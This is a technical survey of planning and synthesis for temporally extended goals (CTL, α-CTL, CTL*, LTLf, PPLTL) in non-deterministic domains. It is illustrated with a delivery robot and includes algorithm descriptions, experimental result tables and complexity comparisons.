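Actions with many possible outcomes are difficult to handle for a planner that processes states one by one. For example, if each of seven open doors could close by itself during one robot action, that action would have 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes, and the plan would have to cover all of them. A symbolic planner can often describe the 128 outcomes with a small diagram, because it only needs to record that each of those doors may be open or closed.

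Pistore and colleagues compared their planner with SimPlan, one of the few other planners at the time that could handle temporally extended goals in non-deterministic domains. SimPlan explores states explicitly, and they present the comparison as showing the benefits of symbolic search.

They also found that the algorithm for extended goals added little overhead compared with leading algorithms designed only for reachability goals. An owner who only wants the robot to reach a place therefore loses fairly little by using the more general algorithm.

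The size of the control automaton also depends on the form of the extended goal. It stays small for a sequence of subgoals such as AF(p ∧ AF(q ∧ AF r)), where the robot works on one subgoal at a time and each further level adds one context. It can grow much faster for AG(AF p ∧ AF q ∧ AF r ∧ …), where many subgoals are pending at once and each added subgoal multiplies the number of possible orders.

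### α-CTL: a "next" that chooses an action

On the whole domain, the CTL formula AF dock is false in the Hall, although "return" is a strong plan. Pereira and de Barros, in *Planning under Uncertainty for Extended Reachability Goals*, remove this mismatch by changing the logic. In their logic, α-CTL, the operator "next" refers to the outcomes of one action that the agent chooses. With a small α to distinguish its operators from those of CTL:

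- AXα φ holds in a state if some action there has only outcomes that satisfy φ.
- EXα φ holds in a state if some action there has at least one outcome that satisfies φ.

The states that satisfy AXα φ are thus the strong preimage of φ, and those that satisfy EXα φ are its weak preimage. The other operators are fixpoints of these two. AFα dock is the least fixpoint that starts with {Dock} and adds Hall by return and Store by exit. It is true in the Hall, so a strong plan exists from there. The meaning of the formulas depends on actions, even though the formulas don't mention them.

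A model checker for this logic becomes a planner if it remembers which action it used to add each state. Pereira and de Barros apply it to extended reachability goals, which consist of a condition φ₁ to preserve along the way and a condition φ₂ to achieve at the end:

| Grade | α-CTL formula |
|---|---|
| Weak | E(φ₁ Uα φ₂) |
| Strong | A(φ₁ Uα φ₂) |
| Strong cyclic | AGα E(φ₁ Uα φ₂) |

According to the theorems in *A logic-based agent that plans for extended reachability goals*, the planner returns a plan of the requested grade if one exists and otherwise fails. The strong plans it returns have the shortest possible worst case, and the weak plans have the shortest possible best case. Checking a formula takes time proportional to its length times the number of states.

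The condition φ₁ can itself be a temporal formula about routes that the agent doesn't take. Pereira and de Barros imagine a vacuum cleaner whose route should always pass near a charging station without having to visit one. Suppose the delivery robot should go to the Store while remaining certain that it could get home within two steps. The condition to preserve is:

```
dock ∨ AXα dock ∨ AXα AXα dock
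```

The condition holds in the Dock, in the Hall because the robot can take the action "return", and in the Store because it can take "exit" and then "return". So with a badge, the robot can use the plan "leave, badge, stay". This plan would fail in CTL if the corresponding condition were evaluated on the execution structure, because the plan never takes the robot home from the Hall.

A drawback is that each operator chooses its own action. In the Hall, AXα dock is true because the robot can return, and AXα hall is true because it can idle, but no single action does both. Pereira and de Barros point out that the conjunction of two such formulas means only that the agent can choose between them, so its truth doesn't guarantee a plan that meets both.

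Nested operators can also be satisfied by different actions in the same state, so the formula for a strong cyclic goal can be true when no strong cyclic plan exists. If creep is disabled, for example, the robot can only enter the Store by rushing, and there is no strong cyclic plan. But EFα store is true in the Hall because the robot could rush. AGα EFα store is also true there, because the robot can satisfy the outer operator by idling, which keeps it in a state where it could rush.

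The published pseudocode for the planner has the same gap. It computes the set of states for the inner formula once and then keeps the actions that are sure to stay in that set. In this example it discards rush and keeps idle and return, so it outputs a plan that never reaches the Store, although according to the theorem the planner should fail. A correct planner has to recompute the inner set after each deletion, as in the nested fixpoint algorithm. The problem can't arise for weak and strong reachability goals with a plain condition φ₁, because the formula contains only one temporal operator.

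### PACTL-XR

Menezes, Pereira and their co-authors presented a newer α-CTL planner, PACTL-XR, in 2025. The condition to preserve must be a propositional formula, so the planner doesn't handle the vacuum cleaner's charging stations. For strong plans, it starts from the states that satisfy φ₂, repeatedly takes the strong preimage, and discards states that violate φ₁. For weak plans, it uses the weak preimage instead.

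For strong cyclic plans, the planner alternates between two phases. It first collects the actions that may lead towards the goal through states satisfying φ₁. It then removes those that may lead out of the collected set, and repeats the first phase without them. When creep is disabled, the second phase removes rush. When the planner repeats the first phase, it finds no way from the Hall to the Store and correctly reports failure, even though the strong cyclic formula is the same as in the older work.

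This alternation needs at least three fixpoint computations, compared with one for a weak or strong plan. The planner can avoid the extra work if the user already knows the dead ends, the states from which the goal cannot be reached. In the delivery domain, the owner would set φ₁ to ¬stuck and φ₂ to store. The planner would then discard rush immediately because Stuck violates φ₁, so it would need only one fixpoint computation and no second phase.

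The shortcut depends on the user's knowledge being complete. If the building contained another trap that φ₁ didn't exclude, the first phase would accept an action that might lead either to the Store or to that trap, and the simplified algorithm has no second phase to remove it. The user would then get a weak plan instead of the strong cyclic one they had asked for.

Menezes, Pereira and their co-authors compared the symbolic version, PACTL-XR-Sym, with PRP, a planner from 2012, and its 2024 successor PR2. All three searched for strong cyclic plans in four domains. A planner scored one point for solving a task within a second and none for failing to solve it. If it took longer than a second, up to the limit of 1,800 seconds, it scored 1 − log T / log 1800, where T is the time in seconds. A solution after 42 seconds, for example, earned about half a point. The table gives the total scores.

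| Domain | PRP | PR2 | PACTL-XR-Sym | PACTL-XR-Sym, given dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 10.51 | 15 | 13.58 | 14.57 |
| Triangle-Tire | 10 | 10 | 9.92 | 9.99 |
| Island | 16.69 | 30 | 27.46 | 28.97 |
| Travelling | 10 | 10 | 9.93 | 9.99 |

PRP solved two thirds of the Island tasks. Every other planner solved every task in every domain, as PRP did in the remaining three.

PACTL-XR-Sym clearly beat PRP in Gripper and Island, but PR2 had the highest score in all four domains, tied with PRP in two of them. The claim that PACTL-XR outperforms state-of-the-art planners in some domains therefore holds only against PRP, the older of the two planners it was compared with. Knowledge of dead ends raised PACTL-XR's score in every domain. PRP and PR2 can't use such knowledge, so the last column measures the value of that knowledge as well as the quality of the planner.

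The tasks were also too easy to separate the best planners. PR2's scores are whole numbers, which suggests that it solved every task within a second. PACTL-XR-Sym's scores in Gripper and Island correspond to a typical time of about two seconds per task, or a little over one second when the dead ends are given. Differences this small are weak evidence of how the planners would compare on harder tasks.

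## Building a policy for any CTL* goal

In a CTL goal, every temporal operator has its own quantifier, so each subgoal is true or false at a state. This lets the CTL planner use a list of pending subgoals as a context. In the first half of the shuttle goal, A(FG hall ∨ (GF store ∧ GF dock)), a single A covers six temporal operators, so such a list does not give the planner enough information.

The planner can't split the formula into A FG hall ∨ A(GF store ∧ GF dock). Some executions of the two-context plan settle in the Hall while others keep visiting both places, so the plan satisfies the original formula but neither half of the split version. Keeping the formula whole doesn't work either. No single step affects whether an execution settles in the Hall or visits a place infinitely often, so the goal stays the same after every step and the planner would have only one context for it. If the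 planner marked that context red, every execution would have to leave it eventually, and no plan would qualify because nothing ever removes the goal from the list. Without the mark, every plan would qualify, including one that gets the robot stuck.

### Keeping a record of the execution

The planner needs a finite record of what has happened so far, and an automaton can keep one. It reads the states of an execution one by one and updates its own internal state each time. The standard translation from LTL produces nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states at each step. One choice, for example, may assume that the robot will stay in the Hall from now on, and that choice fails if the robot then leaves. The automaton accepts an execution if at least one series of choices succeeds.

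Guessing works for a single complete execution, but the executions of a plan share their beginnings. Suppose creep has failed ten times. If the automaton now guesses that the robot will stay in the Hall forever, it rejects the execution in which the eleventh creep works. If it never makes this guess, it rejects the execution in which creep always fails. Both executions satisfy the formula, and they are identical up to this point.

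The automaton therefore has to be deterministic, so that its internal state depends only on what it has read. For the first half of the shuttle goal, two internal states are enough. One means that the automaton is waiting for a visit to the Store, and the other that it is waiting for a visit to the Dock. It starts by waiting for the Store and outputs a number at every step:

| Robot's position | Waiting for Store | Waiting for Dock |
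|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2 | 2 |
| Store | 1, then wait for Dock | 1 |
| Dock | 1 | 0, then wait for Store |
| Stuck | 1 | 1 |

The automaton accepts if the smallest number that it outputs infinitely often is even. If the robot keeps completing round trips, that number is 0. If the robot gets stuck, or completes only finitely many round trips but leaves the Hall infinitely often, the number is 1. If it settles in the Hall, the number is 2. Automata with this acceptance rule are called parity automata.

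### Automata that read trees

The second half of the shuttle goal, AG EF store, depends on what could still happen, so an automaton that reads one execution at a time can't check it. The classical solution uses automata that read trees. It grew out of Alonzo Church's problem, posed in the early 1960s, of constructing a system whose outputs stand in a required relation to its inputs, whatever inputs arrive. Kupferman and Vardi's *Synthesis with Incomplete Information* (journal version *Church's problem revisited*) solves this problem for CTL and CTL*. It treats a program as a rule that maps each history of inputs to an output. The possible input sequences form the branches of a tree, and the specification has to be true of this tree.

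Unfolding a plan's execution structure from the initial node also produces a tree, which branches wherever an action has several outcomes. A tree automaton starts at the root and sends a copy of itself to each child of the current node. The copies may have different internal states. The automaton accepts the tree if some choice of these states makes every branch pass the parity test.

For AG EF store, the automaton's internal states can be the CTL planner's two contexts for this goal, "keep" (numbered 0) and "route" (numbered 1). At each node outside the Store, the automaton chooses one child to get "route", and every other child in the tree gets "keep". A branch that stays on "route" forever fails the parity test because the only number that recurs is 1. Guessing which child should get "route" is harmless here because EF store needs only one branch to succeed and the guess doesn't constrain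 the others.

With such automata, planning takes four steps:

1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that satisfy the goal.
2. Build a second automaton that accepts exactly the trees that some plan can produce in the domain.
3. Combine them into one automaton that accepts a tree only if both do.
4. Test whether the combined automaton accepts any tree at all.

For the second step, Pistore and Vardi label each node of the tree with a domain state and an action. At a node labelled (Hall, creep), for instance, the domain automaton requires exactly two children, one for the Store and one for the Hall.

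The final test is a game in which one player chooses the actions and the automaton's next internal states, and the opponent chooses which child to visit. In the delivery domain, suppose the robot is in the Hall and waiting for a visit to the Store. Idling forever, rushing, and always returning to the Dock all lose, because the robot either never reaches the Store or may end in Stuck. The first player wins by choosing creep and assigning "route" to the child in the Store, which completes the search for the Store, and "keep" to the child in the Hall, which starts a new search. If the opponent makes creep fail forever, the first automaton outputs 2 from then on and the second stays in "keep", so this branch passes both tests.

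After a visit to the Store, the first player has to choose return in the Hall, because more creeping would never complete a round trip. The winning strategy is thus the two-context plan, whose contexts come from the automaton's internal states. If a parity game has a winning strategy, it has one that depends only on the current position, so if any plan exists, one with finite memory does too. If the first player can't win, no plan exists, however much memory the robot has.

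### Turning a CTL* goal into an LTL goal

Most work on synthesis tools has gone into LTL. Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov (2017), in *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis*, point out that both tracks of SYNTCOMP, the synthesis competition, used LTL specifications. They therefore looked for a way to solve CTL* problems with an LTL tool. In their method, the system outputs extra marks, which the user never needs to see. The marks indicate which existential subformulas the system must satisfy at each point, and which branch satisfies each one.

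The shuttle goal has one existential subformula, EF store. Let the mark "promise" be 0 where the plan makes no claim about EF store, and otherwise the number of a marked branch. At every node, each numbered mark points to one outcome of the next action, and follow₁ is true when the actual outcome is the one that mark 1 points to. With two numbers available, the translated goal is:

```
(FG hall ∨ (GF store ∧ GF dock))
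∧ G(promise ≠ 0)
∧ G(promise = 1 → (G follow₁ → F store))
∧ G(promise = 2 → (G follow₂ → F store))
```

The second line requires the plan to promise EF store everywhere. The last two require an execution to reach the Store if every outcome from the promise onward follows the marks. Other executions don't have to reach it.

The two-context plan satisfies this formula with a single number. The promise is 1 at every node:

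| Node | Action | Outcome that mark 1 points to |
|---|---|---|
| Dock, towards Store | leave | Hall |
| Hall, towards Store | creep | Store |
| Store, towards Dock | exit | Hall |
| Hall, towards Dock | return | Dock |

From any node, following the marks leads to the Store. If creep fails, the execution has departed from the mark, and the same promise applies again at the Hall node. "Leave, idle" can't satisfy the formula, because its only execution follows the marks, however they are placed, and never reaches the Store. A plan that rushes has the same problem in Stuck.

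LTL can do this even though no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF store. The proof of that result uses the fact that removing executions from a structure can't make an LTL formula false. If someone removed the successful creeps from the marked plan, the formula would stay true, but the marks would point to an outcome that no longer exists. Executions can't be removed this way in synthesis, because the environment can always choose any of its inputs. Bloem and colleagues stress that the reduction works for this reason and that it is impossible in model checking.

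The domain must meet the same condition. LTL synthesis tools don't take a separate domain as input, so the formula has to include the domain's rules. One input bit can determine whether a rush or creep works, with rules such as G(hall ∧ creep ∧ works → X store). Each value of the bit then corresponds to an outcome the domain allows, so a mark can't point to an impossible one.

Some goals need more than one mark. Suppose the owner also wants E FG hall, which means it must be possible for the robot to settle in the Hall. At the Hall node where the robot creeps, the branch for EF store goes through success and the branch for E FG hall goes through failure, so the two promises need different marks. Bloem and colleagues prove that the number of marks needed never exceeds the total number of states in the automata for the existential subformulas. With that many marks available, the LTL goal has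 a solution if and only if the CTL* goal does.

Marking can require a larger plan. Suppose the goal requires that some execution spend exactly two steps in the Hall before reaching the Store. The plan "leave, creep until in the Store, stay" satisfies this goal because creep can fail once and then work. But that execution leaves the same node first through failure and then through success, and a mark can point to only one outcome per node. The marked plan therefore needs a second Hall context. In a similar example by Bloem and colleagues, the smallest system grows from two states to three.

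The reduction is also poorly suited to proving that no plan exists. LTL tools often prove this by negating the formula and searching for an environment that defeats every system. The translated goal is a long conjunction of short parts, which is easy to handle with automata, but its negation is a long disjunction. Bloem and colleagues estimate that this method could be triply exponential in the worst case. A tool that solves the parity game for the original formula avoids the added complexity.

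### Experiments and later tools

Bloem and colleagues compared the reduction with a specialised CTL* synthesiser, built by Khalimov and Bloem, on nine specifications for arbiters, which give competing clients access to a shared resource. They ran the reduction with two LTL solvers, one based on SMT (automated solving of logical constraints) and one based on games. The table gives times in seconds for the smallest number of marks that allowed a solution, with a three-hour limit.

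| Requirement on the arbiter | Clients | CTL* tool | LTL, SMT | LTL, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can always stop granting for good | 3 | 25 | 40 | 7 |
| Can always stop granting for good | 4 | 7,380 | timeout | 30 |
| Can also grant any one client forever | 2 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Can also grant any one client forever | 3 | 6,360 | timeout | timeout |
| Can always keep a request waiting | 3 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
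| Can always keep a request waiting | 4 | 2,920 | 68 | 70 |
| Gives one client priority, can reset | 2 | 60 | 14 | 9 |
| Gives one client priority, can reset | 3 | timeout | 4,318 | 26 |
| Only existential requirements | 1 | 3 | 1,855 | timeout |

One of the two LTL solvers was fastest in six cases. The specialised tool was fastest in the other three, including the specification with only existential requirements. Bloem and colleagues conclude that the reduction is practical when a goal has few existential subformulas, and the shuttle goal has one.

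These times depend on a good guess at the number of marks. With the number that the theory guarantees is enough, the SMT solver took 1,735 seconds instead of 2 on the three-client arbiter that can keep a request waiting, and the game solver timed out. A user would therefore start with one mark and add more only when the solver fails. All nine specifications have solutions, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on impossible goals.

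Few other tools accept full CTL*. In his thesis *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), Khalimov described the specialised tool as the only CTL* synthesiser he knew of. The tool limits the size of the system and raises the limit after each failure, so it never proves that a goal is impossible. Carelli and Grumberg (2024), in *CTL\* Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses*, instead complete a partial program in which some conditions and assignments are blank and variables may take infinitely many values. Their algorithm translates the program and the CTL* specification into logical clauses, with unknown predicates in place of the blanks, and a solver looks for predicates that make all the clauses true. The method can also show that no way of filling the blanks satisfies the specification. But someone has to write the partial program first, whereas a planner starts only from the available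 actions.

LTL tools have continued to improve. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) reports that its tool solves significantly more SYNTCOMP problems than its competitors, and much faster. The tool combines the automata method with partial exploration of the game and guidance from machine learning. The reduction lets a CTL* planner use such a solver unmodified, although the published timings for the reduction come from 2017 solvers. Such planners are in demand in control engineering. The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that many applications need branching-time properties, such as AG EF goal.

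### The planning spectrum

An owner who mainly wants weaker or stronger versions of an LTL goal may not need to write CTL* herself. Pistore and Vardi let her write an LTL formula φ with a sequence of As and Es in front of it. The sequence gives the order of turns in a game between a hostile player (A) and a friendly player (E). A.φ specifies a strong plan, E.φ a weak plan, and AE.F p a strong cyclic plan to reach p.

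There are infinitely many such sequences, but only eight differ in meaning. Two turns in a row by the same player amount to one longer turn. Players may pass, which makes AEAE equivalent to AE. If the friendly player can win AEAE, she can win AE by imagining that the hostile player passes on his second turn. If she can win AE, she can win AEAE by passing on her first turn, which gives the hostile player a longer first turn. Every finite sequence therefore reduces to one with at most three letters, which leaves six cases. The other two are the infinite alternations, which differ only in who starts.

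The translation into CTL* uses one additional label, w, which the planner may place on the nodes of the plan's tree as it likes.

| Turns | What the plan must ensure | CTL* formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | every execution meets φ | A φ |
| AEA | success can always become certain | AG EF w ∧ A(F w → φ) |
| AEAE… forever | φ holds if the friendly player keeps getting turns | AG EF w ∧ A(GF w → φ) |
| AE | every beginning has a continuation that meets φ | AG EXG w ∧ A(FG w → φ) |
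| EA | success can become certain on some execution | EF w ∧ A(F w → φ) |
| EAEA… forever | like AEAE… after a lucky start | EF AG EF w ∧ A(GF w → φ) |
| EAE | like AE after a lucky start | EF AG EXG w ∧ A(FG w → φ) |
| E | some execution meets φ | E φ |

The label w makes it possible to evaluate φ on the whole execution from the start. Translating AE.φ more simply as AG E φ would give the wrong meaning, because CTL* evaluates the inner E φ from each state onward, ignoring what came before. For φ = F p, the simpler translation gives AG EF p, whereas AE.F p corresponds to the weak-until formula for strong cyclic plans.

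Goals other than reachability need the finer distinctions. In the example of the block tower that may be bumped, the robot can satisfy AE.FG tower because there is always a continuation in which nobody bumps the table. Under the infinite alternation, it can satisfy GF tower by rebuilding the tower every time, but not FG tower, because the hostile player can knock the tower over on each of his turns. If the goal is only to maintain a condition, just three of the eight differ: A, EA and E.

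The delivery owner could use AEAE… forever with GF store ∧ GF dock. The two-context plan satisfies this goal with w on its Dock node, because the Dock stays reachable and any execution that visits it infinitely often must pass through the Store each time. "Leave, idle" fails, as does any plan that might rush. The goal is weaker than the shuttle goal, because a plan that returns to the Dock after every failed creep also satisfies it.

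To find a plan, Pistore and Vardi build a tree automaton for the CTL* formula, let it guess where w goes, and combine it with the domain automaton as before. This takes time doubly exponential in the length of φ, and they prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. E.φ on its own is easier because one suitable path through the domain is enough, and an LTL model checker can search for it.

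Their language can't combine requirements of different strength, such as reaching p in a strong cyclic way while maintaining q with certainty. Pistore and Vardi consider this its greatest limitation compared with CTL and CTL*. The shuttle goal is such a combination, because it places a condition on every execution and also requires that the Store remain reachable.

### When the robot can't see everything

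So far the robot has always known which state it is in. If it can't tell the Hall from the Store, it can't carry out the two-context plan, which tells it to exit after a successful creep and creep again after a failed one. Whenever two histories look the same to the robot, its plan has to prescribe the same action after both.

Kupferman and Vardi illustrate the problem using a program that schedules print jobs for two users. The specification requires that the printer never print a paper by the first user that contains a bug, but the scheduler can't detect bugs. It can still meet this requirement by refusing all of that user's papers, unless another part of the specification forbids this.

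For LTL, the automaton can guess the missing information and check that no possible guess violates the specification. Branching goals are harder. The tree now has branches that differ only in hidden inputs, and the plan must take the same actions on those branches. No finite automaton can check this, because such branches may be arbitrarily far apart in the tree.

Kupferman and Vardi avoid the check by using a smaller tree, with one branch for each sequence of visible inputs. Any labelling of this tree is consistent, because the plan chooses only one action for each visible history. The automaton still has to cover the hidden possibilities, so Kupferman and Vardi use an alternating automaton, which can send several copies of itself to the same child. In the printer example, one copy can handle the case where the paper has a bug and another the case where it doesn't. The automaton accepts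 a plan only if both copies accept it.

### What each logic costs

EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and 2EXPTIME is the class solvable in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n) for an input of length n.

| Logic | Model checking | Synthesis | Synthesis with incomplete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
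| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Kupferman and Vardi give the entries for synthesis. Pistore and Vardi cite the result for LTL model checking, and Zhao gives the one for CTL*. CTL model checking takes polynomial time because each subformula needs only a simple fixpoint computation. The input to model checking lists the execution structure state by state, while the input to synthesis is only a formula, which has to include any rules of the domain.

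By this measure, CTL* is no harder than LTL, and both are exponentially harder than CTL when the plan has to be built. LTL synthesis is hard because the environment is free to act. Deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one execution meets it, is only PSPACE-complete. For CTL and CTL*, satisfiability is already as hard as synthesis.

The two exponentials in LTL and CTL* synthesis come from different steps. Translating a formula of length n into a nondeterministic automaton can take about 2^n states, because the automaton records which subformulas the rest of the execution should satisfy. Making it deterministic adds the second exponential, because the new automaton has to track all the choices the old one could have made. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) states that the resulting automaton has doubly exponentially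 many states but only exponentially many different parity numbers.

Solving the resulting game takes time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of parity numbers. The total time is still doubly exponential, because raising 2^(2^n) to the power 2^n gives 2^(2^(2n)). CTL avoids the second exponential because each quantifier covers a single temporal operator, whose automaton is easy to make deterministic.

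The translation of Bloem and colleagues keeps the total at two exponentials, even though it can make the formula exponentially longer. It may need exponentially many marks, and the LTL formula contains a part for each of them. But the automaton for a conjunction can check the parts separately, so its size is roughly the sum of the sizes of the automata for the parts. The formula's nondeterministic automaton therefore remains only exponential in the size of the original goal.

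Sometimes the plan needs that much memory. Suppose the robot scans parcels with n-bit codes, and someone later shows it a code and asks whether it has scanned that parcel. An LTL formula that requires the correct answer grows only polynomially with n. But there are 2^n codes, and the robot must remember which ones it has scanned, so its plan needs a context for each of the 2^(2^n) possible sets of scanned codes. With five-bit codes, that is about 4.3 billion contexts.

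The complexity of planning also depends on how the domain is described. Pistore and Vardi list the domain state by state and treat it as fixed, so their bound depends only on the length of the goal. For a fixed goal, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states. A compact description using N yes-or-no facts can represent up to 2^N states, so planning becomes exponential in N even for a fixed goal. Zhao's proof with the two-player game shows that this is unavoidable in the worst case. If the goal may vary too, planning for a CTL* goal still takes only doubly exponential time, because the compact description adds a single exponential in N rather than a third exponential on top of the goal's two. However, CTL loses its advantage in model checking, because even checking whether a state is reachable is PSPACE-hard with a compact description.

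Hidden information also makes synthesis harder than the table suggests when the goal is simple and the domain is large. A robot that can't see its position may have to keep track of the set of states it could be in, and a domain with N listed states has 2^N such sets. The table doesn't show this increase because its synthesis entries give complexity only in terms of the formula's length, and that complexity is already exponential or worse in the worst case with full information.

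Pistore and Vardi expect many planning problems to have large domains and relatively simple goals, so the running time's doubly exponential growth with the size of the goal may not be the bottleneck. But the arbiter experiments suggest that even short goals can take a long time. For the arbiter that can always stop granting, adding a fourth client raised the specialised CTL* tool's time from 25 seconds to over two hours, although the specification grew by only half.

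## Goal languages that give up part of CTL*

Since about 2013, most planning researchers who work on temporal goals have used languages less expressive than CTL*. They usually drop both endless executions and existential quantifiers, because many tasks need neither. A robot sent to fetch one load can stop once it has brought the load back, and its owner may not care what else could have happened on the way.

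### Goals for executions that end

LTLf is LTL on finite traces, where a trace is the sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ that a plan produces before it stops. It has the same grammar as LTL. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, define its two basic operators as follows:

- X φ holds at position i if i < n and φ holds at position i + 1.
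- φ₁ U φ₂ holds at position i if φ₂ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ₁ holds at every position from i up to j − 1.

F and G are abbreviations, as in LTL. An execution meets the goal if some finite prefix of it satisfies the formula, so the robot may stop at the end of that prefix.

X φ is false at the last position whatever φ is, so ¬X store and X ¬store no longer mean the same thing. An older approach evaluates an ordinary LTL formula as if the last state repeated forever. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* shows that this approach preserves all the equivalences of LTL and that deciding satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete.

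With either approach, GF store and FG store both mean only that the robot is in the Store at the end. The robot can't end in two places, so it can't meet the goal GF store ∧ GF dock, and LTLf therefore can't express "keep delivering". Safety goals also become weaker, because a robot can satisfy G ¬stuck by stopping at the Dock before it has done anything.

LTLf suits a single delivery, F(store ∧ F dock), which means that the robot visits the Store and later the Dock. A planner translates this formula into a deterministic automaton that starts in the state "empty", moves to "loaded" when the robot is in the Store, and then moves to "done" when the robot is in the Dock. The planner runs the automaton alongside the domain, so it searches over pairs of a domain state and an automaton state. Any pair that contains "done" is a goal state, so the temporal goal becomes a reachability goal.

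No strong plan exists, because creep may fail forever. The nested fixpoint search for strong cyclic plans finds this one:

| Position | Automaton | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | empty | leave |
| Hall | empty | creep |
| Store | loaded | exit |
| Hall | loaded | return |
| Dock | done | stop |

The automaton's state serves as the plan's context and tells the robot whether to creep or return when it is in the Hall.

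The hardest step of LTL synthesis is making the automaton deterministic, and this step is simpler for LTLf. In both logics, the standard translation produces a nondeterministic automaton. One can then build a deterministic automaton that tracks the set of states the original could be in. This is enough on finite traces, because the new automaton only has to check whether the set contains an accepting state at the end.

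On an infinite execution, the list can be misleading. An automaton for FG hall guesses the moment from which the robot will stay in the Hall. If the robot alternates between Hall and Store forever, each visit to the Store refutes every guess made so far, and each return to the Hall allows a new one. The list therefore contains a live guess infinitely often, although no single guess survives. To distinguish this case from one where a guess does survive, LTL tools need a more complicated construction, and they then have to solve a parity game. An LTLf tool only has to solve a reachability game.

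The worst case is no better, since the list can still take doubly exponentially many values. In *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, Hofmann and Claßen (2024) note that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for both logics but that LTLf tools usually perform better. They use LTLf goals for agents whose environment can act any number of times before the agent responds, such as a coffee robot whose customers may order at any moment. The user supplies a program that leaves some choices open, and the algorithm looks for a policy that makes those choices so that the goal holds however the environment behaves.

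Even a simple goal can have a large automaton. If a lift has to serve n passengers in any order, the goal is F served₁ ∧ … ∧ F servedₙ, and the automaton needs a state for each set of passengers the lift may already have served. With 20 passengers, that is over a million states.

### Looking back instead of ahead

The lift doesn't need an explicit list of a million states. It only has to remember 20 yes-or-no facts, one for each passenger. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, generalize this observation to every goal written in pure-past LTL, or PPLTL. Its operators describe what has already happened:

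- Y φ ("yesterday") holds if there is a previous state and φ held there.
- φ₁ S φ₂ ("since") holds if φ₂ held at some point up to now and φ₁ has held at every later point.

O φ ("once") is short for true S φ, and H φ ("historically") is short for ¬O¬φ. A plan meets a PPLTL goal if the formula is true in the final state. The single-delivery goal becomes dock ∧ O store, meaning the robot is in the Dock and has been in the Store. PPLTL can express exactly the same goals as LTLf.

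The planner never has to store the history, because of this equivalence:

```
φ₁ S φ₂  =  φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ Y(φ₁ S φ₂))
```

Whether φ₁ S φ₂ is true now depends only on the current state and whether the formula was true one step ago. For example, O store is equivalent to store ∨ Y O store, so the planner needs one additional bit, which is false at the start and records whether O store was true in the previous state.

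| Step | Position | Bit for Y O store | O store | dock ∧ O store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dock | false | false | false |
| 1 | Hall | false | false | false |
| 2 | Store | false | true | false |
| 3 | Hall | true | true | false |
| 4 | Dock | true | true | true |

De Giacomo and colleagues build this bookkeeping into the planning problem itself. They add one fact for each subformula that begins with Y or has the form φ₁ S φ₂, and give every action the same extra effects to update those facts. The new goal is that the whole formula is true in the current state. The number of added facts grows linearly with the size of the goal, and the rest of the problem stays polynomial in size. An existing planner can then solve the problem without any support for temporal goals.

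The update is the same whichever outcome an action has, so the method also works for non-deterministic actions. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the new problem has a strong plan if and only if the original one does, and that the same holds for strong cyclic plans. With m additional facts, the memory has at most 2^m values, while the automaton for an LTLf formula may need a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's size. Planning in non-deterministic domains is accordingly EXPTIME-complete in the size of a PPLTL goal, but 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of an LTLf goal.

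This doesn't make LTLf goals easier, because they may have no short translation into PPLTL. The robot that has to remember which of 2^n parcel codes it has scanned needs about 2^(2^n) contexts, so a past formula for that goal must contain roughly 2^n temporal subformulas. The best known algorithms for translating between the two logics take triply exponential time. PPLTL is useful when the goal is naturally about the past. For example, De Giacomo and colleagues give H(bus → Y(¬bus S fare)), which requires a passenger to have paid a new fare before every bus ride.

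They implemented the method in a tool called Plan4Past. To measure how much time the method adds, they rewrote ordinary reachability goals as PPLTL goals in 322 planning competition problems from two deterministic and two non-deterministic domains. Existing planners took little longer on the rewritten problems than on the originals.

De Giacomo and colleagues also compared Plan4Past with two older tools that build the goal's automaton explicitly. In the deterministic domains, with goals of up to 20 conditions and a limit of five minutes, the older tools ran out of time far earlier. In the non-deterministic blocks world, Plan4Past was competitive with the better of the two but only sometimes faster, and in the other non-deterministic domain none of the tools solved many problems. To make the comparison fair, they chose goals that are short in both logics, so the experiments don't test goals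 that are short in LTLf but long in PPLTL.

### Endless goals with an ordinary planner

Past formulas can also be part of goals about infinite executions. In 1990, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli classified LTL properties by placing a past formula α under simple future operators, as in G α, F α, GF α and FG α. "Keep delivering" has the form GF α:

```
GF(dock ∧ Y(¬dock S store))
```

This means that, infinitely often, the robot is in the Dock and has visited the Store since it was last in the Dock. The formula is equivalent to GF store ∧ GF dock. In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2025), Aminof and colleagues use Manna and Pnueli's classification to extend both finite-trace logics to infinite executions. The extended logics can express everything LTL can, and synthesis for PPLTL+ is EXPTIME-complete.

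Goals of the form GF α also have the practical advantage that each has a deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts an execution if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner used such automata in *Fair LTL Synthesis for Non-Deterministic Systems Using Strong Cyclic Planners* (2013) to solve endless goals with planners designed to reach a state once.

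Patrizi and colleagues run the automaton alongside the domain and look for a plan that always keeps an accepting state reachable. An ordinary strong cyclic planner isn't quite suitable, because its plan may stop at the first accepting state. They therefore add a fictitious outcome to every action that may lead to an accepting state. This outcome leads to the same state but also makes a new fact, "ok", true, which is the planner's goal.

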